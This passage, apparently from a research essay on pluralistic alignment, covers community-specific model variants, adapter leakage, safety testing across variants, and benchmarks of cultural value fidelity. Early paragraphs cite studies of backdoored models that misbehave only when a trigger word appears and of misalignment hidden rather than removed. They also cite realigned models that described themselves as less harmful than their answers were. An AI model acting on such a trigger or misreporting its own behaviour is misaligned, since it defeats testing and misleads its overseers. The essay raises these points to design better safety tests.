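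Domingues and colleagues found more encouraging results with control adapters, training one for each of 12 datasets on each of eight models. Leakage was close to zero. But these adapters learned ordinary good answers, not the values of communities that disagree, and each model had only 12 adapters, far fewer than a thousand.

If 1% of the variants in a catalogue of 1,000 fall below the safety floor, ten communities get an unsafe model. A test of 50 randomly chosen variants would miss all ten unsafe ones about 60% of the time, so each variant needs its own test. To be 95% confident that a variant fails on less than 1% of prompts, a developer needs about 300 prompts without a failure, or 300,000 for the whole catalogue. Combined configurations add many more cases to test.

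Asking a variant about itself cannot replace testing its behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that after corrective training, smaller versions of GPT-4.1 described themselves as less harmful than their answers actually were.

A model that serves several communities from shared weights should be tested with each community's label. Betley and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a certain word appeared in the prompt, and Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove misalignment only hid it until such a trigger appeared. A community's label could act as a trigger, and the model would then pass every test run without that label. Developers can also check all variants' answers with one separate safety filter, which no adapter can alter. Such a filter should catch weapon-making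 instructions more easily than subtle lies.

### When the base model is replaced

All these tests apply to one base model. When the developer moves to a better one, existing adapters usually stop working. An adapter adjusts particular weight matrices, so it doesn't even fit a model with layers of a different width.

An adapter that fits a new model can still change the wrong things if that model was trained from scratch. The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Suppose that in the old model, unit 1 responds to religious language and unit 2 to legal language, and in the new model it's the other way round. An adapter that strengthened unit 1 to represent a religious community would strengthen the new model's response to legal language instead. Steering vectors have the same problem.

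Transfer is more likely to work between closely related models. The honesty vector that partly corrected the misaligned Llama-3.3-70B came from the same model before the risky financial training, so the direction still worked to some extent after that training. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method couldn't find a direction for one trait in a model, but the researchers recovered the trait by transferring a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model. The paper leaves open how far its broader findings apply to other models or hold after fine-tuning.

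Prompts are text, so they are easy to move between models, but their effects can change. The prompt that made Gemma 3 27B endorse almost every restriction on human rights had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4. If a provider switched between two such models, a community's prompt might produce a caricature of the community's values or stop working, even though nobody had edited it.

Training data can also be reused on a new base model, but leakage has to be measured again. The 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues used produced an average shift of 0.565 in one model and 0.001 in another. Tang and colleagues found that after the same hallucination training, without steering, attacks succeeded 61% of the time on one model and 91% on another. A developer who expects to change base models should therefore keep each community's training data, written description and test questions, and repeat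 the tests of fidelity, separation and leakage before moving users to the new variants.

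## Tests on real communities

To show that two variants are separate, a researcher has to compare them with members of the communities they are meant to represent. Surveys, chatbot preference data and online forums supply human answers for this comparison. But most existing tests measure how well a model predicts people, and a model can do that fairly well while missing most of the difference between their communities.

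### What a test has to show

In the running example, each variant is 0.25 from its own community and 0.45 from the other. This pair would pass a test that only checks whether each variant is closest to its own community, even though the variants have lost 71% of the difference between the communities. The separation ratio detects that loss but would pass two perfect variants if somebody had swapped them, so a convincing test needs both measures.

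The difference between the variants also has to exceed the noise. A researcher can measure the noise by dividing one community's members at random, making a variant from each half, and comparing the two. The researcher can also reverse the order of the answer options. If that changes A's answers by more than the difference between A and B, the separation may depend on the questionnaire. The test questions should also be new to the variants, and some should be requests for advice.

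All of this requires members of both communities to have answered the same questions, which rules out some well-known datasets.

| Data | Who answered | Number of answers | Same questions for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, as used for CuMA | People in 65 countries | 500,000 | Mostly |
| OpinionQA, one survey | 10,000 Americans | 731,000, on 77 questions | Yes |
| PRISM, after filtering | 1,400 people | 8,000 | No |

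The figures for OpinionQA and PRISM come from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). Surveys like the first two give a distribution of answers for each group, so a researcher can calculate fidelity and separation directly. But they use fixed questions and usually group people by country or demographics, and these groups may not match the communities a developer wants to serve.

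Each PRISM participant had their own conversations with chatbots, so no two people judged the same pair of answers. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether a model predicts a person's choices, but not to measure how far apart two communities are on a given question. It also has few participants from most countries. The 1,500 original participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and some countries, including Nepal, have none.

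Community Alignment covers only five countries, so it provides little evidence about small communities elsewhere. The results of Eldagla and colleagues suggest that when a method fails to separate people on PRISM or Community Alignment, the data may be the cause.

### Thousands of communities on Reddit

The test with the most communities treats each subreddit, a forum on the website Reddit, as one community. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, collected 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits. GPT-4o summarised the values expressed in each subreddit's 50 most popular posts, and the style and stances of the top 20 comments under a post. The models receive this profile, a post, and about four comments that differ in popularity and sentiment. They then have four tasks:

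- Choose the comment that the community preferred.
- Predict how the community's preference was divided among the comments.
- Write a reply in the community's manner.
- Look at a divided preference and identify which of several communities it came from.

Lin and Wei infer the preferences from votes. Reddit publishes only a comment's score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, so they estimate the number of upvotes U from the score and the share of upvotes on the whole post. They then add a constant α₀ to each estimate and calculate

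share of comment i = (α₀ + U_i) / Σ_j (α₀ + U_j).

The constant α₀ stops a handful of votes from producing extreme shares. If it were 10, two comments with 90 and 10 upvotes would get 83% and 17%, while two with 9 and 1 would get 63% and 37%. These are shares of votes, not of people, because one person can upvote several comments. People also upvote jokes and helpful links, so a popular comment may not express the community's values.

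Lin and Wei tested 17 models, of which the table shows six. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and estimated shares.

| Model | Preferred comment chosen | Divergence | Highest share given to the right comment | Community identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.136 | 33.5% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.131 | 32.3% | 84.3% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.114 | 34.5% | 82.2% |
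| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.8% | 0.136 | 33.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.113 | 9.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 0.246 | 26.1% | 47.4% |

Choosing at random among the four comments would find the preferred one about 25% of the time, so the best model was only 15 points above chance. Lin and Wei write that accuracy rose steadily with model size, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly better than the 32-billion one.

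The models may not have predicted the divided preferences any better than a model that gave every comment the same share. The average entropy of the estimated shares is 1.54, which must be in bits because four options allow at most 1.39 in natural units. Shares of 60%, 22%, 11% and 7% have about this entropy. A prediction of 25% for each comment diverges from those shares by 0.11 bits, which roughly equals the best score in the table if Lin and Wei also measured divergence in bits.

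DeepSeek-R1 had that best score, but it gave the highest share to the right comment less often than chance would. It also identified the fewest communities. Lin and Wei suggest that deep reasoning interferes with rigid classification. A simpler possibility is that their limit of 1,024 tokens per answer cut off the model's reasoning before it reached a conclusion. R1 did best at writing replies in a community's manner. However, the judging models scored those replies on tone and style, so two variants could do well while taking the same position.

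*CommunityBench* measures knowledge of communities more than separation between variants, because no task includes the same question for two communities. Several models did well at identifying communities, the task that looks like the most direct test of separation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 mostly did this by recognising what a community talks about, since they kept 92% and 94% of their accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the preference shares and left only the text. A model can tell a gardening forum from a car forum this way without knowing how their members' values differ.

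The models did worse on subreddits with few subscribers, which Lin and Wei connect to the amount of data available about a community. Their way of estimating preferences may also contribute. Small forums have fewer votes, so the added constant makes the shares more equal and leaves less of a preference to predict. Richer profiles helped every model they tried. Raw conversations worked better than GPT-4o's summaries, and summaries worked better than a forum's basic description. Park and colleagues similarly found that interviews worked better than demographics.

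### Communities with little training data

Tests on Sri Lanka and Nepal cover groups that write in languages with much less text than English. A 2026 competition on pluralistic values asked entrants to make one system answer value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes an entry based on Llama-3.1-8B and compares one shared rank-16 adapter with a separate adapter for each country. The training data had 790 Chinese questions, 366 Indonesian and only 203 Sri Lankan.

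| | China | Indonesia | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 78.8% | 68.7% | 83.4% |
| Shared adapter | 78.5% | 71.5% | 89.0% |

Sharing weights barely lowered the Chinese variant's score and seems to have helped the Sri Lankan one. Of the 5.6 points that Sri Lanka gained, 3.9 came with the shared adapter and 1.7 with 85 extra questions adapted from a Sinhala exam collection. The Indonesian gain is less certain, because copies of the questions with the options reordered raised that score from 68.9% to 71.5%, and the separate adapter may not have had those copies.

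The result suggests that small communities can benefit from sharing weights with larger ones, but it is a mild test of interference. Each country had its own questions in its own language, so the model never had to give opposite answers to the same question.

In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) examined disagreement within one country. They collected 2,148 YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal, and three native speakers labelled 300 of them by the writer's stance on migration, main reason, value orientation and emotion. They then asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash to answer six questions as each of six personas defined by these four attributes. The same speakers labelled the 108 answers without knowing which persona the model was playing.

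The answers matched the persona's stance 59% of the time, its reason 75%, its value orientation 69% and its emotion 77%. All four matched in only 33% of answers. Nyachhyon and colleagues conclude that models can adopt single attributes but rarely combine them. If errors on the four attributes were independent, though, all four would match in 24% of answers (0.593 × 0.750 × 0.694 × 0.769). The low combined rate could therefore come from errors on individual attributes, without the attributes interfering with each other. Some apparent errors may also come from wrong labels, since the native speakers often disagreed about which persona a comment expressed.

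The models were about as faithful to personas with collectivist Nepali values as to those with individualist values closer to Western defaults, scoring 70.4% and 68.5% respectively on value orientation. There were so few answers that the experiment could have missed a gap of up to about 20 points.

### When a community disagrees with itself

Suppose 60% of a community holds one view and 40% the other. A variant that always gives the majority view has an error of 0.40, and the minority never sees its own position. Like sampling at temperature zero, always giving the majority view can also erase or exaggerate the separation between communities. Yet this variant does better on common metrics. If the test is to predict each member's answer, it is right 60% of the time, while a variant that gives the two views in their true proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

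Log loss, the average of −log p for the answers people gave, avoids this problem. In the 60/40 community, a variant that assigns 60% and 40% to the two views has a loss of 0.67, and one that assigns 99% to the majority view has a loss of 1.85. Computing the score requires the model's probabilities or enough samples to estimate them.

Training data can lose minority views if it keeps only the majority answer to each question. In the Indonesian part of the competition, five people had answered each question, and for 72 of the 366 questions two answers tied for first place. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke got 65.1% accuracy when they trained on the majority answer and 68.9% when they kept all five votes as separate examples. Keeping the votes also gave the model five times as many examples, so the preserved disagreement may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the variant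 still expresses the minority view.

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) proposes checking predictions within each group of people who share a value perspective, because a model can be correct on average and wrong about every group. Its training method adds a penalty when the average prediction for a group differs from that group's answers. One version, though, assigns a test answer to a group using the rater's explanation of that answer, which a deployed model wouldn't have before giving advice.

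### Grouping people by their values

If a community's members disagree, their demographic label may be the wrong unit for a value configuration. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues tested an alternative called a value profile, a short description of what a person seems to care about. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the profile from some of the person's ratings, and a second model, Gemma 2 9B, uses it to predict the person's other ratings. They trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the rest.

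They measured how much a description R tells the model by how far it reduces the log loss:

I(R) = loss with no information about the person − loss with R.

Gemini wrote each profile from a set of example ratings. The share of the examples' information that the profile keeps, I(profile)/I(examples), exceeded 70% on all four large datasets. The profile therefore keeps most of what the model could use in the examples, though this may still be a small part of what makes people differ. One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, has no human raters, so Sorensen and colleagues treated each written value or duty in it as if it were a person.

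They then looked for a few profiles that could represent everyone. Their algorithm selects two, four or eight profiles from 100 candidates and groups people by which one best predicts their known ratings. Two clusters kept 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on a dataset of toxicity ratings. Eight clusters did about as well as an individual profile for each person. Clusters kept at least 20% on hate speech ratings and ValuePrism but worked less well there, so a few types may not describe all kinds of disagreement.

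The clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic variable with as many groups or more. Two clusters beat country for toxicity, and four beat political ideology on OpinionQA. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), the lead researcher calls the clusters "far more predictive" than demographic groups of the same size. The clusters have an advantage in this comparison because the algorithm assigns people to them based on their earlier ratings on the same task. On OpinionQA, the demographic variables were more informative than the profiles when the model received all of them together. That dataset consists of political questions, and the variables included political affiliation.

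The clusters could show a developer when one community needs more than one variant. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. On the toxicity ratings, the clusters cut across every demographic group and reflected people's tolerance for offensive language. If a community's 60/40 split follows a division like these, two variants may represent its members better than a single variant that alternates between their views. However, the system can't assign someone to a cluster until that person has supplied ratings.

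### Do the differences survive a change of format?

The strongest critique of these tests comes from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They took 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys, with answers from 15 countries, and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then reversed the order of the options, or required the model to answer with an option's text instead of its number. Such changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is the standard deviation of the differences between countries, and equals about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

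This is a serious problem for claims that a model's default values match a certain country. Its effect on separation depends on whether a new format shifts all variants equally. Suppose reversing the options raises yes answers by 10 points for both variants in the running example, from 65% to 75% for A and from 45% to 55% for B. A's error falls to 0.15 and B's rises to 0.35, but the separation stays at 0.29. If only B's answers rise, the separation falls to 0.14. Khan and colleagues tested the models without community prompts in this test, so their results don't show which happens.

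They did use such prompts in another experiment, in which the models answered as people from each of the 15 countries. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt optimised by an algorithm, they were 1.94 times as far. The 1.94 figure is similar to the earlier result of Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, whose models were about twice as far from the Japanese answers as the American answers were. The 6.14 figure is suspiciously large. If countries typically differ by about 0.11 per question, the models' answers were about 0.7 of the whole scale away from people's, which is further than random answers would usually be. A mismatch in scoring might have contributed.

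Neither ratio shows whether the Japan variant was closer to Japan than to Brazil. The models ran at temperature zero, so each gave essentially one answer per question, while a country's position reflects many people's answers. That difference alone may account for part of the distance.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a result more like collapse. The models' profiles for different countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six cultural dimensions. But Chae and colleagues found that prompts with only a country's name exaggerated the differences between countries. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models, questions and measures, but a developer can't predict from either one whether a new set of variants will be too similar or too different.

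Models usually matched a country's values better when questioned in its language, though with exceptions. Samway and colleagues showed with human rights scenarios that changing the language can also change a model's position. If a researcher tests A's variant in English and B's in Hindi, some of the difference between them may come from the language. Testing both variants in both languages would separate the effect of the language from that of the variant.

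### Forced choices and missing answers

A questionnaire can also create a preference by leaving out an option. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. The forced answers might still show a weak tendency, but a researcher who saw only those answers would have overestimated its importance.

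The Nepali study found the same problem with models that code free text. When three models had to assign a persona to every comment, they agreed with each other more than the native speakers did (a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they also assigned personas to the 39% of comments in which the native speakers saw none. Adding a "no persona" option brought the models' labels much closer to the human ones. Agreement between several judging models is therefore weak evidence that they have coded two variants' answers correctly.

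Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run cultural tests publish their test plans in advance and look for conditions where their own results fail. They don't conclude that the tests are worthless, and they cite other researchers who argue that models' values are stable in some narrow settings. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to format. The checks still take few enough resources to repeat for every new model.

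### From survey answers to advice

Little evidence connects a variant's survey answers to its advice. Huang and colleagues found a weak correlation between questionnaire answers and chosen actions, but they tested models' default characters. Nyachhyon and colleagues cite a more relevant 2024 study by Kharchenko and others, in which models could tell countries' cultural values apart but didn't apply them consistently when giving advice.

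A hiring experiment suggests one reason. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which they preferred. Telling the models to explain their reasoning before choosing changed some preferences greatly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was 0.77 for long-term versus short-term thinking but only 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy. Advice normally comes with reasons, whereas a survey answer is often a single number, and this alone could make the two differ.

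Results for a few values don't predict results for the rest, either. When the same researchers grouped countries by one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups barely resembled those based on all six, both in human data and in models' answers. A variant that represents a community's views on hierarchy may therefore misrepresent its views on family or religion.

Members of both communities could judge the advice directly. A researcher would show them unlabeled replies from variants A and B to the same request and ask which better reflects their values. If 70% of A's members and 40% of B's choose A's reply, the 30-point difference shows that the variants differ in a way the communities notice. Better writing would attract both groups about equally, so it would add little to the difference.
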